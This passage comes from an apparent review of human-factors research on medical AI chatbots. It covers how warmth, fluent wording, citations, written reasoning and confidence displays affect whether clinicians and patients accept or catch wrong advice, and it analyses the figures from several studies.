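Someone who has just heard agreement has no reason to change their choice, so the gap between 45.7% and 1.2% is not very surprising. The result for voice is more useful but imprecise. Each voice gave only 162 contradicting recommendations, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of several percentage points. The researchers also wrote the cases and recommendations, had no clinician validate them, and did not score any option as correct. The 45.7% therefore shows only how often people followed advice that may have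 been good or bad, and it can't be used to calculate RAIR or RSR.

One health experiment did find a large effect. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested how Indian community health workers responded to correct and incorrect advice from chatbots with different framings. In the clearer scenarios, workers trusted 90% of the incorrect advice from a chatbot framed as a friend, compared with 9.1% from one framed as the health department. The paper's figures imply that they also trusted less of the friend's correct advice, about 75% compared with 90.5% of the department's.

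This can't all be attributed to tone, because a message from the health department has authority as well as formality, and the paper reports that the authoritative tone prompted workers to stop and reflect. The estimates are also rough. The friendly chatbot raised the odds of accepting incorrect advice about sevenfold compared with a neutral one, but the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 40 times. Still, the participants were health workers judging health advice, so the result is more relevant to a clinic than one from a quiz about dolphins and elephants.

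There is even less evidence for clinicians. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *Empathy Cuts Both Ways in Clinical AI*, discuss a study in which a decision-support system adapted its explanations to the user's emotions. Users rated it as more reliable and trustworthy than a basic system that used the same prediction model. Sorin and Klang object that the study did not test whether users made better decisions or spotted errors. In *Authors' Reply* (2026), Bae, Zhang and colleagues agree that their study did not evaluate appropriate reliance.

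In these experiments, the effect of warmth seems to depend on its form. Emojis and praise have small or inconsistent effects on behaviour, and may even make a system less convincing. Presenting the chatbot as a friend may have a much larger effect. A hospital can't conclude from the null results that its own warm chatbot is safe, because none of them is precise enough.

### What warmth is good for

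Illness is frightening and often embarrassing, and a kind reply has value of its own. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) reviews research in which users rank an empathetic, non-judgemental tone among what they value most in emotional support from chatbots. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), a study of a chatbot that coached people to exercise, some participants felt cared for and found that motivating. One of them said empathy helped when stress was at a comfortable level but did much less when the stress was extreme. Participants also got more relief from the exercises the chatbot suggested than from how it suggested them.

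Warmth might also make the advice more accurate by encouraging people to say more. People often leave out important facts, as they did in the Oxford trial, and may leave out more when a subject embarrasses them. In *Designing Around Stigma* (2026), users of a menstrual health chatbot saw it as a safe place for sensitive questions, partly because they perceived it as feminine. They still did not simply believe it, and one checked a recommendation with her sister before passing it on to a friend.

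None of the experiments on checking could have detected whether warmth leads patients to disclose more, because the participants had no symptoms of their own to disclose. As a rough calculation, suppose a neutral chatbot is right for 90% of patients who give a complete account and 50% of those who leave out something important. If half of patients give a complete account, it is right for 70% overall. If a warm version is 8 points less accurate for both groups, 70% of patients must give it a complete account for it to match the neutral version's overall accuracy. That is a big change to expect from tone, and asking directly about recent operations might achieve more. But if the designer can add warmth without losing accuracy, any extra disclosure would raise overall accuracy.

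*Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* also cites evidence that a warm, human-like style lowers the risk people perceive in using a chatbot. This may make someone more comfortable asking about a sexually transmitted infection, but it may also lead them to skip checking the answer.

*Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots* surveyed caregivers seeking guidance on children's infections. Warmth significantly affected their satisfaction overall, but 18 of them rejected any empathetic language from an AI as performative or manipulative. A warm tone made the chatbot less credible to them. A setting that lets people choose a plainer style would suit these users, provided that both styles give the same medical advice.

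### Human-like or machine-like

Designers can go further than a warm tone and give the system a name, a face or a human voice. The main argument for this is that it gets more people to use the system. *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses* cites studies in which a more human appearance made medical chatbots feel more socially present, raised trust and encouraged continued use. Participants in the symptom-checker experiment also found the human-like voice easier to understand, which could greatly help an older patient listening to instructions about medicines.

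The main argument against warmth is that it may lead people to trust the system for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), a study of chatbots with adjustable personalities, concludes that human-like design increases engagement and trust but also fosters misplaced trust. According to *What's the Difference?*, Milford and colleagues go further and argue that medical AI for patients should be recognisably non-human. They argue that human-like systems can confuse patients about whether they are dealing with a doctor, introduce cultural biases about who looks trustworthy, and compete with the doctor-patient relationship.

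The voice experiment weakens the hope that a robotic voice alone would make people more careful, but it doesn't address other objections to human-like design. A patient who mistakes a chatbot for a nurse has been misled, even if she would have followed a robot's advice just as readily. She might also assume that someone is monitoring her case.

Until there is better evidence, a sensible default is to be kind about the person's situation and neutral about the medicine. Telling the breathless woman "That sounds frightening" acknowledges how she feels, but "There's no need to worry" is a medical claim, and in her case it is false. The chatbot can express sympathy while it asks about her leg and her operation, and then give its conclusion in plain words, without praising her theory or posing as her friend. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* also recommends making it clear that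 a chatbot is a tool and not a friend.

A team can build this by having the model work out the medical answer under neutral instructions and adding sympathetic wording afterwards. That should limit the effect of warmth on accuracy. The rewrite can still soften a warning, so someone needs to compare the two texts.

### Testing a warm version against a neutral one

Warmth can affect both the model and the user, so a buyer or designer needs to test for both effects. Testing the model comes first because it is cheaper and needs no participants.

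1. **Put the same cases to both versions.** The tester writes each case in four forms: the symptoms alone, the symptoms with an expression of fear or sadness, the symptoms with a plausible wrong diagnosis, and the symptoms with both. Clinicians score the replies without knowing which version produced them. They should record missed emergencies separately, because a small rise in average error could hide a large rise in false reassurance.

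2. **Prepare matched answers for people to judge.** The tester collects real wrong answers from the product, along with some right ones, and writes each in a warm and a neutral style. The wrong answers should include both false reassurance and false alarm. A clinician confirms that the two styles make the same claims with the same urgency. Otherwise the test will mix up the effect of tone with the effect of content.

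3. **Check that the versions feel different.** A few dozen people rate them for warmth. If the neutral version already scores well above the middle of the scale, the test needs a plainer one too.

4. **Randomly assign people to a style and record their first and final decisions.** The tester then compares RAIR and RSR between the styles, and notes whether people looked anything up or asked for a clinician. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in RSR from 60% to 50%, the test needs about 390 decisions per style in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong. It needs more if each person contributes several.

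5. **Repeat the test with distressed users.** Calm volunteers are poor stand-ins for someone alone with chest pain at night. The tester can recruit people who have recently sought care for a worrying symptom and give them vignettes close to their own experience. Nobody should receive deliberately wrong advice about their own symptoms. To study disclosure, the tester can let patients describe a real problem to either version, with a clinician reviewing every reply before the patient sees it, and count how many of the important facts each version brings out.

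The team should decide before the test how much extra error it would accept in return for patients disclosing more or feeling more comfortable, because a version that users love will be hard to reject afterwards. If the test shows that the warm version does harm only when it wrongly reassures people, the team may be able to reduce that harm by keeping the warm tone in its questions and removing it from any reply that tells a patient to stay at home.

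## Presenting fluent answers, explanations and sources

Designers also have to decide how polished the answers should be, how much reasoning to show, and whether to cite sources. They usually add reasoning and sources so that users can check an answer. But in a recent study of dermatology physicians, those who thought a source supported the AI's answer accepted more correct advice and more incorrect advice.

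### Whether fluency reduces checking

Few studies have tested fluency directly by giving people the same medical claims in smooth and clumsy versions, then counting how often they checked or accepted the wrong ones. Sánchez found no such tests among studies of clinicians, and most of the research cited on this point did not vary fluency.

The idea comes from older psychology research. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment in which Reber and Schwarz showed people true and false statements in black or yellow type on a white background. People judged the black statements, which were easier to read, true more often than chance, whether or not they were true. They judged the yellow ones true at chance level. That is an effect of legibility, though, and a chatbot's answer is legible whether it is written well or badly.

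Text that is easy to read may also help people find errors. *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency* cites evidence both for and against this. In one experiment, people asked how many animals Moses took on the ark were more likely to notice the mistake (it was Noah) when the font was hard to read. In another, an infographic that was easier to take in than a news story helped people identify false health news. In the earlier account of checking, polish could lead people to check more or less, because it may lower the perceived chance of error, *p*, but a clear answer also takes less effort to check, which lowers *c*.

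Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) came closest to a direct test in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*. They gave 1,222 people short answers on topics such as appendicitis and the *Titanic*. Some people read the answers on a static encyclopedia page, some watched a chatbot appear to type them, and some heard them from a voice assistant. The content was the same in all three formats, and half of the answers each person received contained errors. One of these answers advised making loud noises near a wolf so that it won't notice you.

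In both experiments, people were better at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones when they read them on the static page than when they heard them by voice. They also did worse with typed answers than with the static page, but that difference was statistically significant only in the second experiment. Fluency can't explain these differences, because participants found the voice harder to follow than text and found the two text versions about equally easy. People who found the information easier to understand rated it as more credible, but the researchers measured ease and did not vary it.

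Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, call the problem the "Fluency Trap", though their experiment doesn't establish that fluency is the cause. They asked 81 people to rate polished passages about silk, matcha and quantum computing from 0 (fabricated) to 10 (factual). With no other cues, people gave the fabricated passages 6.28 on average and the true ones 5.78, a difference that could easily be chance. But the researchers didn't test clumsily written versions, and they excluded people with expert knowledge of the topics. Readers without that knowledge might do just as badly with awkward text.

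Two other studies reasonably describe a risk of fluent text, but they also didn't compare it with anything else. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, found that people evaluating chatbot answers relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser, and let well-written errors pass. Chen and colleagues use the term "fluency illusion" for polished advice on type 2 diabetes that sounds more authoritative than its clinical content warrants. They draw on patients' accounts and on ratings and interviews with seven endocrinologists.

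Simply having an answer may matter more than how well it reads. In five experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice that was usually wrong nearly eliminated people's willingness to withhold judgement. Rewarding accuracy made them seek the advice less and withhold judgement somewhat more, though still far less often than people without AI. The paper suggests that a fluent answer makes people feel they know enough to respond, but a clumsy answer might have the same effect.

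Designers therefore have little reason to make answers harder to read. This would make the advice harder to understand, and the idea that people would check it more is speculative.

### The dermatology citation study

The evidence on sources is better. Chanda and colleagues built a system called CORA, which searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers from the passages it finds, and cites the ones it used. They tested it with 46 physicians from 21 countries, who each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, making 736 decisions in total.

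The study added one step to the before-and-after method. After seeing CORA's answer and the cited passages, the physician rated whether each passage contained enough information to support that answer, then kept or changed their own original answer.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. CORA had given wrong advice in 17 of those 23 cases.

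The physicians behaved very differently depending on whether they thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer. The table covers the decisions that count towards RAIR or RSR.

| Did the physician see support? | Switched to CORA's right answer (RAIR) | Kept a right answer against CORA's wrong one (RSR) | Corrections | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 93 | 15 |
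| No | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 17 | 2 |

Physicians made most of their corrections and most of their new errors when answers seemed supported, with 93 corrections and 15 new errors, a net gain of 78 right answers. When answers seemed unsupported, they made 17 corrections and 2 new errors, a net gain of 15. Corrections outnumbered new errors by about 6 to 1 when answers seemed supported and 8.5 to 1 when they didn't. Physicians were therefore slightly more selective when they saw no support, but in those cases they also left 33 of their 50 wrong answers uncorrected.

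The physicians were sensible to treat support as a good sign. In the decisions covered by the table, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases (84%) when the physician saw support and in 50 of 75 (67%) when the physician didn't. But the physicians accepted too much wrong advice and too little right advice. Following CORA in all 144 supported cases would have increased the net gain from 78 to 98, although they would have abandoned all 23 of their right answers instead of 15.

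In the invented hospital audit, the AI contradicted 70 of the clinicians' 700 right answers and offered 240 corrections. At the rates found without perceived support, clinicians would accept about 82 of the corrections, make about 6 new errors and finish with 776 right answers. With perceived support, they would accept about 185 corrections, make about 46 new errors and finish with 839 right answers. Convincing citations would therefore do more good than harm unless a new error was more than about 2.6 times as harmful as a missed correction.

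That calculation assumes that seeing support changes what physicians do, and the study doesn't show this. Chanda and colleagues recorded each physician's own judgement of support, made after seeing CORA's answer, rather than randomly assigning supportive citations to some answers and unsupportive ones to others. Physicians who were unsure of their first answer might have been more likely both to find the citation convincing and to switch. Every physician saw citations, so it is also unclear how many of the 15 would have given up their right answer if CORA had cited nothing.

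The figures for resisting wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. Their 95% confidence intervals are 17% to 53% with perceived support and 79% to 100% without it. The intervals don't overlap, so the two groups of decisions probably do differ, but the difference could be much smaller than the 57 points observed.

The setting differed from a clinic in ways that could push the results in either direction. The questions came from exam-style collections, and the researchers used only the fewer than half for which CORA's software classified the evidence it found as sufficient. They highlighted the relevant sentences, which made checking easier, and hid the names of the guidelines and textbook, which removed some of the sources' authority. They also required a rating of every citation, whereas a GP running late might not open any.

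In the experiment reported in *Citations and trust in LLM generated responses*, people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they included citations, even random ones. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have exposed bad sources, or people who were already suspicious may have been more likely to check.

### How a real source can seem to support a wrong answer

CORA's cited passages were all genuine, not fabricated, but the physicians judged only 61% of them to be supportive. The problem arises from how such systems choose what to cite. CORA's software looks for passages similar in meaning to the question. A model checks whether they contain enough information, and the software searches again if they don't. The software then ranks the passages by relevance and passes the top ten to a second model, which chooses an answer and lists the passages it used. The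 check for sufficient information happens before there is an answer, so no step tests whether each cited passage proves the answer.

Suppose the chatbot that tells the breathless woman she has anxiety also links to a health-service page on how anxiety can cause breathlessness, a racing heart and a tight chest. The page is real and accurate, and it describes her symptoms, but it doesn't help distinguish anxiety from a clot in the lung, which can cause the same symptoms. She needs a passage explaining that recent surgery and a sore calf make a clot more likely, and a search for pages about anxiety and breathlessness may never find it.

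A GP who follows the link will find every sentence of the answer confirmed. This check takes effort but has little chance of exposing the error (a low *d* in the earlier account of checking). A better check is to ask whether the passage would still be true if the diagnosis were wrong, as the page about anxiety would be.

Chanda and colleagues call the mismatch between apparent and actual support "grounding miscalibration". They suggest that a citation on the right topic may be more dangerous than no citation, because it makes a wrong answer look verifiable. Their results fit this, though only an experiment that varied the citations could confirm it.

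### Explanations and reasoning

Well before LLMs reached the clinic, people hoped that explanations would protect clinicians from bad AI advice. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested this with an AI that read chest X-rays, some versions of which were deliberately given a systematic bias. Heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI did not undo the harm from the biased versions.

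An LLM can write an argument that a doctor can follow, whereas a heatmap only marks a region. But that argument may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Sánchez notes that explanations produced after a prediction are approximations, and that a persuasive one may raise trust without helping a clinician tell correct output from incorrect output.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a brief reason for each, or step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

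| Format | AI's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) | Gave the AI's diagnosis when it was right | Gave the AI's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 65% (first item) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

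(The ranges in the last two columns depend on whether the explanation was itself correct.)

Radiologists did best when shown the reasoning, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helped them recognise the AI's errors. The table only partly supports this. When the AI was wrong, radiologists gave its diagnosis about as often with the reasoning as with the single diagnosis, so the reasoning seems to have improved resistance to the AI's errors only compared with the list. Radiologists shown the reasoning also received better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its reasoning.

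The researchers tried two ways to separate the effect of the format from that of the AI's accuracy. When they adjusted statistically for whether the AI was right, radiologists still did better with the reasoning. But when they kept only the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, they found no significant effect of the reasoning. Radiologists' accuracy was 94% with the reasoning, 96% with the list and 90% with the single diagnosis. Those percentages imply that only eight cases were left, and scores this high suggest that the AI was right in nearly all of them. This second comparison therefore gives almost no information about how radiologists handle wrong advice.

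The ranked-list result should worry designers more, because a list of possible diagnoses looks like a cautious way to present an uncertain answer. When the first item was wrong, radiologists still gave it as their diagnosis in at least 63% of cases. In three of the 20 cases, the right diagnosis was lower on the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make a list seem complete, so doctors stop looking for others. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. The list was also wrong in different cases from the other formats, and some radiologists would probably have made the same mistakes unaided, as the pathologists in the lung trial often did.

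In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 28 physicians in China each diagnosed five real cases three times, first from the admission record, then after seeing ten suggestions from OpenAI's o1 model, and finally after seeing the model's reasoning. Their scores rose significantly after they saw the suggestions, mainly among those who were not blood specialists. The reasoning added no significant further improvement.

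Yu and colleagues call the model's output "biased" when its list did not contain the right diagnosis, which differs from the systematic bias that Jabbour and colleagues built into their AI. When the right diagnosis was missing, physicians' answers were far more likely to stay the same or get worse, and showing the reasoning did not change this. The odds ratio was 46 after physicians saw the list and 54 after they saw the reasoning, but the confidence intervals ranged from about 6 to nearly 7,000, so both estimates are very imprecise.

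These ratios don't measure how often the model misled people, because a list without the right diagnosis can't help a physician find it, and the analysis combined answers that got worse with answers that merely failed to improve. The physicians had also committed to a second answer before seeing the reasoning, which may have made them reluctant to change it. They rated biased output as less useful, but only after learning the true diagnosis, so the ratings don't show that they had noticed a problem.

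Both studies show little sign that written reasoning helps doctors catch a wrong answer. It may still be worth asking the model to write out its reasoning, because this can make the answer more accurate, but whether to display all of that reasoning is a separate decision.

### Choices a designer can make

Quoting the relevant passage next to the answer saves the user from searching a long document. The dermatology study highlighted relevant sentences for every physician, so its results don't show whether quoting works better than a bare link. Quoting is not enough by itself, since physicians who saw support in the highlighted text still gave up 15 of 23 right answers. The choice of passage probably matters more. A quotation should help separate the suggested diagnosis from the most dangerous alternative, and if the system can't find one that does, it should display a warning that its evidence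 is weak. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing a warning about weak retrieval and a label showing whether a source proves the answer or only matches its subject.

Showing evidence against the answer addresses the weakness of the page about anxiety. For the breathless woman, the chatbot could add a line such as "Two things don't fit anxiety: your knee operation three weeks ago and your sore calf." This gives the GP something specific to examine and the patient a reason to seek help that she could not have worked out herself. The ranked list in the radiology experiment did not test this idea, because it gave reasons for each diagnosis, not facts against the first one. The idea is promising, but designers should test it before relying on it. Objections shown beside a right answer could also lead people to reject it, so the test has to measure RAIR as well as RSR.

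There is only weak evidence on whether the length of an answer affects how well people catch its errors. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge 15 ChatGPT answers to reasoning questions, seven of them with a planted error in the conclusion. The estimated chance of catching a wrong answer was 25% for short answers, 54% for medium-length ones and 31% for long ones. But each question had an answer of only one length, so there were only a couple of wrong answers at each length, and the medium-length ones may have contained easier errors. The longest answer was only 150 words, shorter than many ordinary chatbot replies.

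Another reason to avoid padding is that longer answers can raise users' confidence without being more accurate. *The paradox of information abundance* (2025) reports that people trusted ChatGPT's detailed how-to answers more than Google's concise ones but did worse on a later test of the material. A bare diagnosis, however, would leave the user with nothing to check. A reasonable compromise is to give the conclusion, the two or three facts it depends on and anything that doesn't fit, with the full reasoning one click away.

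Zhang and colleagues made sources quick to check by adding a panel beside some of their passages. The panel showed how many claims had passed verification and listed the sources by name. They compared it with a "Made with AI" banner and with no cue.

| What readers saw | Rating of true passages (0 to 10) | Rating of fabricated passages |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 5.78 | 6.28 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 6.70 | 5.04 |
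| Verification panel | 8.08 | 3.93 |

The panel helped readers far more than the banner did, but the researchers had set it by hand to be right every time. The topic may also account for part of the difference, because the only fabricated passage that readers saw with the panel was the one about matcha. When the team ran its actual verification software on 200 AI answers, the software's score was barely better than guessing at telling true answers from false ones (AUC 0.535, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Counting the supporting evidence alone did no better than chance, partly because many web pages support popular misconceptions. The software took 17 to 26 seconds per answer. It used GPT-4o-mini, and a current model should do better, but a supplier would have to demonstrate that.

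A panel like this gives readers a verdict to rely on instead of making them check the source, and a false "verified" could mislead them even more than an on-topic citation. Until a team has measured how often its verification is wrong, it is safer to leave out the verdict and make checking easier, with a link that opens at the exact paragraph and shows the source's name and date.

A team can test any of these designs by keeping the answers fixed and changing only the sources shown with them. Chanda and colleagues propose pairing both right and wrong answers with sources that support them, only match the topic, or contradict them, and with no source. The most important comparison for safety is between a wrong answer with a source that only matches the topic and the same wrong answer with no source. If RSR is much lower with the source, the team should improve how the system selects citations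 before adding more.

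## Showing how confident the system is

Clinicians and patients can't check every answer, but a system could help them choose which to check by marking the doubtful ones with a percentage, a colour or a phrase such as "I'm not sure". These marks are useful only if wrong answers tend to get lower confidence than right ones. Percentages can be accurate on average even if wrong answers get the same percentages as right ones.

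### Calibration and discrimination

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 answers marked 90% sure, about 90 should be right, and of 100 marked 60% sure, about 60. To measure this, testers sort the answers into bands by stated confidence and compare the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps, with more weight for bands that hold more answers:

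$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in band *b* and *N* is the total. An ECE of zero is perfect.

Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence at random would give an AUC of 0.5.

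Suppose two systems each answer 1,000 questions and get 900 right (the numbers are invented).

| System | Confidence shown | Answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1,000 | 100 |
| B | 98% | 800 | 16 |
| B | 58% | 200 | 84 |

Both systems are perfectly calibrated, but System A has no discrimination. A GP with time to check 200 of its answers has to pick them at random and will come across about 20 of the 100 errors. With System B, the GP can check the 200 answers marked 58% and will come across 84 errors.

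Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. If System B had marked its doubtful answers 80%, the GP would still find the 84 errors among them, and the hospital could correct the percentage after counting the errors. Relabelling can't help System A, because all its answers, right or wrong, are marked with the same percentage.

Even confidence scores with good discrimination can lead to missed errors. A GP who learns to skip checking answers marked 98% will miss the 16 errors among them, perhaps including some the GP would have checked if the answers had been unmarked.

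### How well models judge their own answers

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) asked five models 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams and had each model state its confidence. They then replaced the correct option in every question with "insufficient information".

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Wrong with high confidence | Chose "insufficient information" | Average confidence, right option removed |
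|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 81% | 3% | 19% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 91% | 18% | 38% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 90% | 25% | 37% | 87% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 75% | 91% | 22% | 16% | 97% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 99% | 50% | 24% | 100% |

On the ordinary questions, GPT-5's confidence was close to its accuracy, while the other four models were overconfident. When the options no longer included the right answer, even GPT-5 picked a wrong one 81% of the time, and its average confidence was far above its success rate.

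This only partly imitates a patient who leaves out her operation, because the questions still contained all the facts. A model might have worked out the right answer, failed to find it in the list and chosen the nearest option. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a signal calibrated on complete cases will stay calibrated on incomplete ones.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues also criticize the models for barely lowering their confidence when warned that details might be missing. This criticism is weaker, because the warnings didn't change the questions and accuracy stayed about the same, so a calibrated model had no reason to become less confident.

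A model's reported confidence can fail completely to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks* (2026) found a negative relationship between the confidence models reported and whether they were right. A clinician who checked only the low-confidence answers from such a model would catch fewer errors than one who checked the same number of answers at random.

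### What users infer from an answer

Most chatbots don't display a confidence figure, so users must judge from the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared people's judgements with the model's internal confidence, which is the probability, hidden from users, that the model assigns to its chosen answer. Participants read questions with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The questions covered general academic subjects and trivia, and the models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o.

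People overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. The models' internal confidence was therefore a useful guide to which answers to doubt, but their ordinary explanations did not convey it. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject were no better than others at judging which answers were right.

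In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the wording of the phrase about confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure") and the length of the explanation. People's confidence followed the wording closely. It also rose with length, although long explanations didn't help them separate right answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54, compared with 0.57 when people saw only the answer and the phrase about confidence). Designers who follow an expression of doubt with a long explanation may therefore weaken its effect.

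The researchers then asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They simulated this from their existing data by keeping only the responses in which the wording happened to match. People's confidence was then better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

Matching the wording improved participants' judgements but not the accuracy of their own answers to the multiple-choice questions. People could tell that an answer was doubtful, but they didn't know enough to replace it. A GP who sees "not sure" next to "anxiety" can examine the patient's leg, but the same words help the woman at home only if they come with something she can do.

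### Random doubt also raises accuracy

An earlier experiment gives reason to interpret such results cautiously. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Some had no AI, and the others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong on half the questions. For two groups, half the answers opened with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but…").

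| Group | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no doubt expressed | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| AI, first-person doubt | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |
| AI, general doubt | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |

First-person doubt raised overall accuracy by about nine points, and the smaller rise with general doubt was not statistically significant. Comparing each group with the people who had no AI gives an RSR of roughly 51% without doubt, 74% with first-person doubt and 62% with general doubt. (These are rough figures, partly because most people without AI searched the web.)

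The researchers assigned the doubt at random, so it was no more common on wrong answers than on right ones, yet it still helped. One reason seems to be that first-person doubt made people warier of the whole system. When the AI was wrong and expressed no doubt, people in the group that saw first-person doubt on other answers were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw doubt.

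Being wary of all the system's advice helps when half of it is wrong, but would help much less if the system were right 95% of the time. Wariness also has a drawback, since people who saw the system express doubt in the first person were less willing to use it. Kim and colleagues advise teams to test their wording on users before release.

### Doubt about an answer, a claim or a word

A single reply can contain several claims, some much more likely to be correct than others. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether it helps to show users which parts of an answer are uncertain. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, with answers from GPT-4o-mini that were wrong half the time. Participants could open the links in an answer or search the web.

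The first group saw no indication of uncertainty. The second saw a bar with one percentage for the whole answer. The third saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The fourth saw the answer with its less certain words shaded red. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences from the first group.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Opened a link | Searched the web | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Accuracy |
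|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | no clear change | no clear change | 4.09* | 61.7% |
| Single claims | 66.9% | 31.8%* | 24.7%* | 3.96* | 64.6% |
| Words | 73.0%* | no clear change | no clear change | 4.16 | 64.8% |

None of the displays made people more accurate. The shaded words made them agree with the AI more, by similar amounts whether it was right or wrong. This may be because the shading shows how likely the model was to choose each word, and that likelihood can be low because several other words would have worked as well. Seeing a harmless adjective shaded red does little to help readers judge whether the diagnosis is right.

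The diagram of claims reduced checking the most. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that it let people judge reliability without looking elsewhere. The results give this some support, because people with the diagram searched more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right, so some of the checks they skipped were probably unnecessary. But their accuracy didn't improve, and they were less sure of their answers. A medical team should be reluctant to replace outside sources with percentages the model produced about itself.

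The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused these differences, because the three displays also differed in appearance and in how uncertainty was calculated. The diagram also set out arguments that the other groups didn't see in that form. The researchers deliberately left the model's estimates unchanged, including their overconfidence, so a signal that better separated the model's correct outputs from its errors might have helped more in any of the three formats.

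### The traffic-light trial

The most encouraging result comes from the research team that earlier planted errors in ChatGPT's advice to physicians. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in using AI worked through six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Unlike in the earlier trial, both groups of physicians got the same flawed advice.

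Half of the physicians also saw two cues when they opened a recommendation. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets. The second was a rating of that particular recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured light. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour, according to the trial's registry entry:

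- **Red:** the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy.
- **Orange:** the average was at or above that accuracy but below 100%.
- **Green:** all three models were 100% confident.

Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the vignettes with the three flawed recommendations, scores on those vignettes would have risen by about 15 points. But part of the gain could have come from physicians following correct advice more readily, so it doesn't show that RSR rose.

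The trial also can't show which cue worked, because every physician in the treatment group saw both. The light may have directed them to the right cases, or the benchmark figure may have reminded them that ChatGPT makes mistakes and made them warier of all six recommendations. The second explanation is credible because half of the advice was wrong in both studies, and in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, random doubt raised accuracy just by making participants warier.

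The difference matters to a buyer because a benchmark figure costs nothing to display, while the light needs three more model calls per answer. And if wariness explains the gain, most of it would disappear in a clinic where the advice is nearly always right. A trial with four groups (neither cue, the figure alone, the light alone, both) could separate the two effects.

The colour rule also has a weakness, because it compares two different kinds of number, the models' stated confidence and accuracy on a benchmark. If the rating models are overconfident, as four of the five in the exam-question study were, their average confidence will rarely fall low enough to turn the light red.

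### Why three models can agree on a wrong answer

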